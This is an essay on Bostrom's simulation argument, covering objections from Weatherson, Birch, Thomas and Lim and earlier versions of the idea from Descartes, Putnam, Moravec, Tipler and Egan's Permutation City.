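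Thomas quotes part of Bostrom's answer, which is that in a world where most people are simulated, almost everyone who takes their perceptions at face value is misled, and someone who knows this can't simply trust her own. Thomas also draws on Chalmers to answer the point about eyes. People who grow up in a sufficiently detailed simulation use the word "eyes" for the organs that they and their neighbours see with, so they do have eyes in their sense of the word, and having eyes is no evidence either way.

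Weatherson shows that the principle depends on a view about what evidence is, which the 2003 paper does not defend. Bostrom's answer shows a drawback of rejecting that view. If 99.9999% of people are simulated and everybody trusts their eyes and concludes that they are human, all but one in a million will be wrong. An externalist can accept this and say that the one in a million had better evidence than the others. Weatherson concludes only that it is permissible, not required, to be confident that you are human. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson objected more broadly that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty, because not knowing which person you are need not give you a precise probability of being each one.

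### Trusting physics but not your hands

Jonathan Birch objects to what he calls Bostrom's selective scepticism. To establish the three alternatives, Bostrom relies on scientific evidence about how powerful computers can become. But to apply the indifference principle, he has to suppose that our evidence doesn't show that we have real human bodies. Most of us would say that we know at least as much about our own hands as about the physical limits of computing.

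If our evidence does show that we have real hands, at least one of the three alternatives must still be true, but the argument no longer gives anyone a reason to believe that they are simulated. The other option is to drop the assumption that our evidence about computing is sound. Bostrom does roughly this in the FAQ by arguing from two cases. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true. If we are not, the evidence about computers is sound, and the original argument shows that at least one of the three is true.

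The case in which we are simulated fits the FAQ's wording of the third alternative well enough, "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation". In the body of the 2003 paper, however, the third alternative is that almost everyone is simulated, which doesn't follow from our being simulated. Birch points out that our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person, in which case simulated people could be rare. The argument by cases therefore adds a fourth possibility to the original three, that we are simulated although most people are not.

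Birch then argues that these four do not support the original conclusion about credence, because they show only that if we are unsimulated, then some fraction x of people are simulated. Bostrom would need this conditional to make our credence in being simulated at least x. Birch tests that inference on the example of the DNA sequence S. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry S, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you have no reason to think that you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to believe the 60% figure. If you do have such a reason, it is also evidence about whether you carry S, so you shouldn't just set your credence at 60%.

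Putting numbers on the example shows that Birch is right, but that the problem is small when the figure is close to 100%, which is the case that matters. Suppose every whole percentage from 1 to 100 is equally likely at the start, and carriers hear a figure chosen at random from the same range. Someone who hears 60% should then be only about 56% confident of carrying S, while someone who hears 99% should be about 98% confident. When the figure is that high, there are so few non-carriers that its unreliability gives you little reason to think you are one.

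This depends on carriers hearing high figures reasonably often. The corresponding assumption is that simulated people often find evidence that computing power is plentiful. They would find it in an accurate ancestor-simulation if the simulators' own ancestors did. Birch sees no reason to expect simulations to be accurate, since posthumans might enjoy giving simulated people more generous laws of physics than the posthumans themselves have.

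Birch also thinks we cannot infer that the simulators' computers are at least as powerful as the ones that seem possible to us, because the simulators would need only to simulate somebody's experience of reading about powerful computers. He does allow selective scepticism in one unusual situation, described by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which you know that someone else in the same world has exactly your experiences. You can then doubt which of the two you are without doubting your physics. But if the other person's experiences differ from yours, say in the colour of bananas, you can no longer be sure what colour bananas really are.

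### Arguing for the hypothesis directly

Thomas avoids Birch's difficulty by using evidence about computing only on the supposition that we are unsimulated, when there is no special reason to distrust it. He then argues for something that Bostrom does not, that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. His result, for people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth, is:

odds that you are simulated ≥ expected number of simulated people per unsimulated person, supposing that you are unsimulated

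In Thomas's example, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody like you is simulated and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected number of simulated people per unsimulated person is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. If being unsimulated in a world with simulations has a weight of 1, being unsimulated in a world without them has a weight of 9, because it is nine times as likely. Being simulated has a weight of 100, because a world with simulations contains 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The weights are then 100 for being simulated and 10 for being unsimulated, so the odds that you are simulated are at least 10 to 1.

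Even if the simulations are improbable, they can make it likely that you are simulated. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a billion simulated people exist for every unsimulated person. The odds that you are simulated are then at least 1,000 to 1.

This creates a difficulty for anyone who divides credence evenly among Bostrom's alternatives. Suppose that the third alternative would mean a billion simulated people for each unsimulated one, and that you give it a credence of one third. To be consistent, you must hold that if you are unsimulated, the chance that the third alternative is true is only about one in two billion. Few people could defend such a figure from what they know about technology and human motives. Conversely, someone who is sufficiently sure of being unsimulated can conclude that almost nobody ever runs ancestor-simulations in large numbers. Bostrom comes close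 to accepting this at the end of the 2003 paper, where he says that unless we are simulated, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation.

Thomas concedes that an externalist could still resist. We seem to know that the universe is vast and was mostly lifeless for billions of years, and simulators would probably fake that size and history rather than simulate them. If we do know that the universe is like this, we have strong evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas tentatively replies that the appearances already make it likely that we are simulated, which may prevent us from knowing that the universe is as it looks.

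### How much credence to give each alternative

Whenever Bostrom has been specific, his own credence that we are simulated has been below one half, despite the title of his May 2003 newspaper article, *Why the Probability that You Are Living in a Matrix is Quite High*. His 2003 paper recommended dividing credence evenly among the three alternatives, which gives the simulation hypothesis about a third. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) said that the probability might be less than 50% and that "something like 20%" would be quite reasonable. Both figures fit his later remark that we are probably not simulated. In the FAQ he avoids numbers, partly because they would suggest false precision, and adds that many people who find one of the alternatives obvious are overconfident.

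The even division of credence rests on Bostrom's judgement that we have no strong evidence for or against any of the alternatives. It does not follow from the bland indifference principle, which covers only uncertainty about which person you are. Someone who knows more about existential risks, or is more confident about what posthumans would want, could reasonably divide credence differently.

The simulators could give you direct evidence for the simulation hypothesis by opening a window in front of you with a message saying where you are, or by bringing you up into their own world. Bostrom gives little weight to reports of glitches, such as a man seeing flickering pixels in his bathroom mirror, because human minds produce strange experiences anyway and competent simulators would hide their mistakes. He is also sceptical of physics experiments, such as a proposal to look for a lattice in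 space by studying the directions of high-energy cosmic rays. This would detect only a crude method of simulation, and human physicists already use better ones.

Indirect evidence works by making the first two alternatives more or less likely. If we ran ancestor-simulations ourselves, that would be strong evidence against both, and Bostrom says in the 2003 paper that we would then have to conclude that we live in a simulation.

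Thomas disputes this with an example. An unsimulated world creates 100 simulated worlds, each of these creates 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 run no simulations. If all the worlds have equal populations, the odds that you are simulated are 10,100 to 1 before you know whether your own world runs any. If you then learn that it does, it must be one of the other 101, and the odds fall to 100 to 1. Bostrom's inference is therefore safe only if simulated civilizations often reach the stage of running simulations, and in the FAQ he suggests that most may never do so.

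Bostrom thinks the simulation hypothesis changes little in daily life. We know almost nothing about what simulators would want, so the best way to predict what will happen next is still to study the world we see. He recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals. But the hypothesis does give us more reason to take seriously the possibility that simulators might switch our world off, give us an afterlife, or reward and punish us for how we behave. Even unsimulated people couldn't rule out being judged this way, so everyone would have a selfish reason to act morally.

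Drawing on an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2001 that if you might be simulated, you should care less about others, live more for today, and try to be entertaining. Bostrom replies that such considerations may be sound, but that they are weak and that others partly outweigh them.

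## Earlier versions of the idea, from Descartes to Permutation City

Bostrom was not the first person to suggest that our world might be artificial, or even that it is probably a simulation. Four questions help to separate the simulation argument from its predecessors:

1. Does the author think that someone or something could be producing our experience artificially?
2. Does a computer run the minds themselves, or only the world that they perceive?
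3. Does the author compare the number of simulated people with the number of originals?
4. Does the author conclude that we are simulated, or only that one of several alternatives holds?

In Bostrom's paper, a computer runs both the minds and their world. The argument depends on how many people are simulated and how many are not, and it concludes that at least one of three alternatives is true.

### The demon and the brain in a vat

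René Descartes wrote the *Meditations* (1641) partly to find out which beliefs he could not doubt. He first considered that he might be dreaming, and then that a powerful demon might be deceiving him about everything he perceived, including his own body. But the demon could not deceive him about his own existence, since only someone who exists can be deceived. His mind is therefore the only thing in the scenario that is not artificial. Descartes's doubt requires only that the demon be possible, so he doesn't estimate how likely it is or how many people it deceives. He later dismisses the demon by arguing that God exists and is no deceiver.

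In the twentieth century, philosophers replaced Descartes's demon with a scientist who keeps a living brain in a vat and connects its nerves to a computer. The computer supplies the signals that a body in an ordinary world would send. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat*, the sceptic argues that your experience would be the same if you were such a brain. The sceptic concludes that you don't know that you aren't one, and therefore don't know anything about the outside world that would be false if you were.

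Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, notes that people usually take the brain in a vat to be Descartes's nightmare with a new example. The new example adds a computer, but the computer runs only the world, and the mind still belongs to a biological brain. Chalmers calls such a person a biosim in *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation*, published by Nautilus. Neo in the film *The Matrix* is also a biosim, because his body lies in a pod while a computer feeds his senses.

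This greatly affects how many people we should expect to be living in simulations. Each biosim needs a living brain and somebody to look after it, so there is no obvious reason to expect biosims to outnumber everyone else. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, points out that simulators have a much easier job if minds arise within the program, and that Bostrom's argument therefore applies more directly to such simulations than to worlds like Neo's.

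### Putnam's argument and simulated people

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that we can show we are not brains in vats. In his version, every sentient creature has always been in a vat, and there is no scientist outside the vats. Putnam grants that these brains could think any words we can, but denies that their words could refer to the things ours refer to.

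The argument relies on what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls a causal constraint: a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has a suitable causal connection to it. Putnam's illustration is an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never had anything to do with Churchill, so it has not drawn him. Lim, in *Why we are not living in the computer simulation*, sets out the argument in a form that comes from the philosopher Tim Button:

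1. A lifelong envatted brain's word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. Therefore, I am not a lifelong envatted brain.

The first premise holds because the brain in the vat has never encountered a brain, or anyone who has studied one. The second is hard to deny, because anyone who says "my word 'brain' does not refer to brains" is using the last word to refer to brains. If a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is about the brains and vats of its simulated world. The thought is false because it has a body and walks around in that world.

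The proof doesn't cover a brain that was put into a vat recently, because that brain learned its words from real things. In a 2020 survey reported in Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+*, only 8% of philosophers chose this kind of reply as the best answer to scepticism about the external world.

Chalmers thinks that Putnam's argument doesn't carry over to simulated people. The word "brain" may refer to whatever fills the skulls in the speaker's own surroundings, but some words, probably including "philosopher" and "friend", don't depend on surroundings in this way. Chalmers defines "envatted" as having a mind that receives its inputs from a computer simulation of a world and sends its outputs back to it. A lifelong brain in a vat could correctly think "I am envatted" even if it could not correctly think "I am a brain in a vat".

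Lim replies that the test can use a word other than "simulation". If any word refers to one thing for simulated people and another for us, then we are not simulated. But to use "brain" as the test, you have to know that a simulated person's word "brain" does not refer to what you call brains. If you are simulated, it does, because you and your simulated neighbours use the word for the same things. You can therefore rely on the premise only if you already know that you are not simulated.

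Lim also gives a longer argument about worlds with simulators outside them, which Putnam's scenario lacks. Suppose that simulators secretly shape the mind of a simulated man, Simon, so that his word "brain" refers to the biological brains outside. Simon remembers a biology lesson in which the teacher showed the class a brain. If he is simulated, he learned nothing about real brains from that lesson, and his understanding of the word comes entirely from the simulators. Lim argues that Simon would then have to admit that his own reasoning plays no part in his use of the word, even as he thinks this thought. According to Lim, every simulated person must deny being simulated to avoid this incoherence, and he concludes that we are not simulated.

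But Simon need not mean the brains outside the simulation. If by "brain" he means the kind of thing his teacher held up, he did learn about brains that day, and there is nothing wrong with his reasoning. Even if some quirk of language prevented him from coherently believing that he was simulated, he would still be simulated.

Lim also objects, more simply, that our descendants can't be simulating us, because simulated people have no descendants outside the simulation. This is correct, but it doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument, because the simulators would be descended from the people we are copies of.

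### Why Bostrom denies that he is a sceptic

Bostrom starts by assuming that the world is roughly as we think it is, whereas a sceptic starts with doubt and asks for a compelling reason to give it up. He argues from evidence about future technology that we should change some of our beliefs and become more confident that one of his three alternatives is true, which is a positive claim about the world.

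Bostrom also wants to show more than that we can't be certain. If an infinite universe contains a few brains in vats, you perhaps shouldn't give a credence of exactly zero to being one of them, but you have no reason for serious doubt if they are rare enough compared with brains in skulls. Descartes could raise his doubt from the mere possibility of one demon, but Bostrom's argument gives us reason to worry only if a large proportion of people are simulated.

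Someone who decides that we are simulated need not become a sceptic. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers treats the hypothesis as a claim about what the world is made of and where it came from. Under this hypothesis, somebody created physical space and time, and computation underlies physical particles. Tables would still exist, just as they did after physicists discovered quantum mechanics.

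The philosopher Terence Horgan rejects this, because a brain in a vat seems to see objects laid out in space where there are none. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, answers with a comparison to colour. Apples turned out to lack the simple, intrinsic redness they appear to have, yet it is still true that they are red. Likewise, relativity has shown that space is not the absolute container it seems to be, yet it is still true that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. Horgan accepts this treatment of colour but not of space, and I don't think the comparison alone should change his mind, since he holds that space really is as we experience it.

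Even if Chalmers is right about tables, some doubt remains. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* concede that the simulation argument can easily become an argument for scepticism about some kinds of scientific knowledge, because simulators would probably mislead us about some of it. If they compute only tables and chairs and invent the results of microscopic measurements, tables exist but our beliefs about atoms may be false. Bostrom is right that he doesn't argue from doubt, but accepting his third alternative still gives us reason for a good deal of doubt.

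### Moravec's replays of history

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose estimate of the brain's computing power Bostrom used, came much closer to the simulation argument. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, an essay that the magazine *Extropy* printed in 1993, predicted that increasingly intelligent robots would spread through space and turn the matter they found into computers. He estimated how many simulated people this matter could store:

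- A brain takes 10¹⁵ bits, and a person with a body and immediate surroundings a thousand times as many, or 10¹⁸.
- A city of a million people takes 10²⁴ bits.
- The solar system has 10⁵⁶ atoms. At 100 atoms per bit it could store 10⁵⁴ bits, or 10³⁰ cities.
- A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars could store 10⁴¹ cities.
- The visible universe, with 10¹¹ galaxies, could store 10⁵¹ cities.

The last figure should be 10⁵², though a factor of ten makes little difference at this scale. Moravec also thought his figures were conservative, because by one calculation from physics a single hydrogen atom could store up to about a megabyte. He estimated only memory, whereas Bostrom estimated operations per second.

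Moravec did not expect humans to fill these cities, because a human mind with a simulated body would waste resources and compete badly with artificial minds. But he thought the superminds would sometimes think about the human past, much as we sometimes think about a single bacterium. If a supermind remembered a person in enough detail, the memory would be a simulation, and the person would be alive in it. The superminds would replay our entire history many times, with many variations, using an infinitesimal fraction of their energy. Moravec inferred that the present moment "almost certainly is" one of these replays, and most likely one that never happened physically.

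The comparison of numbers is only implicit there, but Moravec made it explicit in a 1995 interview with *Wired*. He argued that robots would re-create us any number of times, while the original happened at most once, so we are much more likely to be in a simulation.

Moravec reaches Bostrom's third alternative without considering the other two. He assumes that our machines will survive to fill the universe and will care enough about us to replay our history. He also has no answer to the difficulty that Birch later raised for Bostrom. If our history is fabricated, the growth in computing power from which Moravec predicts the superminds may be too.

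### Tipler's resurrection of the dead

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler gave the simulators unlimited computing power. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec 1998) summarizes the cosmology behind this, which Tipler had developed with John Barrow. In this cosmology, the universe is massive enough to stop expanding and collapse, and by then intelligent life has spread through all of it as a single mind, perhaps encoded in radiation. The collapse heats the radiation and raises its frequency, which lets the mind think faster and store more. The energy comes from space collapsing faster in some directions than in others. The mind does more computing in each half of the remaining time than in the half before, so it fits an endless series of thoughts into a finite time. Tipler called the end point the Omega Point, a term he took from the Jesuit palaeontologist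 Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

Tipler argued that the Omega Point would bring back everyone who has ever died as an exact simulation. Even without records of them, it could use its unlimited computing power to simulate every possible human being. These minds, like those in Bostrom's argument, are entirely computed. But Tipler was predicting that the dead will live again, so he didn't need to compare the numbers of simulated and original people or settle whether we are already simulated. The comparison would have been easy, because a universe that is finite in space and time contains a finite number of unsimulated people. With no limit on the number of simulated people, the simulated fraction could come arbitrarily close to 1.

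Astronomers reported in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is strong evidence against a collapse. Bostrom's estimate doesn't require the universe to collapse.

### Copies and dust

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) is about Copies, simulations of people made from scans of their brains and bodies. The computer saves work by tracing light rays backwards from a Copy's simulated retinas to determine what it has to compute, with fine detail at the centre of vision and much less towards the edges. Bostrom's simulators use the same kind of shortcut.

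The novel's dust theory comes from Paul Durham, who experiments on a Copy of himself. He has the computer work out the Copy's successive mental states in the wrong order, and the Copy notices nothing. Durham reasons that if the order and location of the states make no difference, the computer isn't needed either. Among all the random events scattered through space and time, some will match the successive states of any given mind, and he concludes that this is enough for the mind to exist.

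In *The Dust Theory*, a list of questions and answers first posted in 2007, Egan admits that Durham's experiment would almost certainly be impossible, because nobody could work out a Copy's state ten seconds ahead without computing thousands of states in between. It would also prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state determines what it will report at the end, whatever route the computer takes. Egan does not take the theory very seriously, but he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers object that the states of a mind must cause one another. He answers that, according to the theory, causation is only correlation between states.

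Egan thinks the evidence is against the dust theory, because our world is far more orderly than it needs to be to contain observers. If every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a world with uniform laws by billions to one.

Moravec's 1998 essay contains what Egan calls essentially the same idea. To see a computer's changing numbers as weather, for example, an observer needs a way to translate them into pictures. In principle, a huge table could do this by listing one picture for each state of the machine. But a similar table could turn the ticks of a clock into any history, so a clock, or the moving atoms of a rock, could count as a simulation of any possible world. Moravec accepts this. He holds that every possible world exists as an abstract object, that ours is one of them, and that a computer merely gives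 us a view of the others.

If he is right, Bostrom's count fails, because it assumes that simulated people exist only if somebody builds the computers. If a rock is enough to run a mind, people with our experiences exist in unlimited numbers even when f_P and f_I are both zero, and accepting either of the first two alternatives no longer gives a reason to reject the third. The meaning of "simulated" also becomes unclear, since the same mind would occur in a brain, a planet-sized computer and a pile of gravel.

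Bostrom therefore needs a rule for what counts as running a program, which substrate-independence alone doesn't supply. The natural rule is that the parts of the machine must affect one another in the right way, and would have behaved differently given different input. A computer that simulates a brain meets this condition, but the clock doesn't, since it ticks the same way whichever history the table assigns to it. Moravec points out in his essay, for another purpose, that finding the book you want in a library of every possible book takes as much effort as writing it, because you have to choose every letter. Similarly, whoever writes the clock's table has to work out the whole history first, and the clock contributes nothing. Egan's point about causation is still a possible reply, but it requires treating a coincidence between unrelated events as equivalent to a working mechanism.

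Moravec also has an answer to Egan's point about order. He suggests that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest worlds that can contain us, just as we come across the number 5 more often than 53,783,425,456. This may explain why our world has simple laws, but it weights worlds by their simplicity instead of counting people. There is no reason to expect this to give the same answer as Bostrom's formula.

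Some physical theories of the universe's distant future raise a related problem. They imply that random fluctuations will occasionally produce a conscious brain with false memories, and that over endless time these brains will outnumber all other observers, including simulated people. One critic, Crawford, concluded that something must be wrong with reasoning from such counts. Bostrom replies that the theories may be wrong instead, and that cosmologists now mostly treat the prediction as a reason to reject them. He could make the same reply to the dust theory, because a theory on which nearly all observers see chaos fits badly with what we see.

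### How Bostrom arrived at the argument

Bostrom's doctoral research was on probability and on how people should reason about their own place in the world. He had also spent years thinking about what future technology might make possible. For a couple of years he tried out a rough version of the argument on colleagues during coffee breaks at conferences, but they would find it only mildly interesting and change the subject.

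One evening, while he was a lecturer at Yale, Bostrom was thinking about the simulation idea on his way to the gym and realized he could make it rigorous. By the end of his workout he had the basic structure of the argument, and he went to his office and wrote it up.

The 2003 paper cites Moravec's books *Mind Children* and *Robot*, but not his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*. Bostrom's website now lists that essay and *The Physics of Immortality* as background reading, and includes *Permutation City* among the works of fiction.

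By 2003, other writers had published the ideas that computers could run whole minds, that history might repeat many times inside them, and that we are therefore probably simulated. Bostrom put the comparison between the numbers of simulated and unsimulated minds into a formula and stated the bland indifference principle. Moravec had assumed that civilizations like ours survive and want to simulate their past. Most importantly, Bostrom included the failure of each assumption as an alternative in his conclusion. A reader who thinks that we will destroy ourselves has a reason to reject Moravec's conclusion but can still accept Bostrom's.

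Chalmers thinks Bostrom should have gone further in this direction. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+* he calls the division between the paper's assumptions and its alternatives fairly arbitrary. He argues that if extinction belongs in the conclusion, so does the possibility that simulated people can't be conscious, which Bostrom rules out by assumption. In Chalmers's own version, we should be highly confident that one of three things is true: we are simulated, simulated people like us are impossible, or they are possible but few unsimulated people like us will create them.

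He also notices a possibility that the formula leaves out. Mature civilizations might create many unsimulated people with experiences like ours, such as robots, or biological humans who re-enact history on other planets. If these outnumbered simulated people, most people like us would be unsimulated even though civilizations matured and ran ancestor-simulations. This is unlikely because re-enacting history on a planet would take far more resources than simulating it, but ruling it out requires an assumption about resources that the 2003 paper doesn't state.
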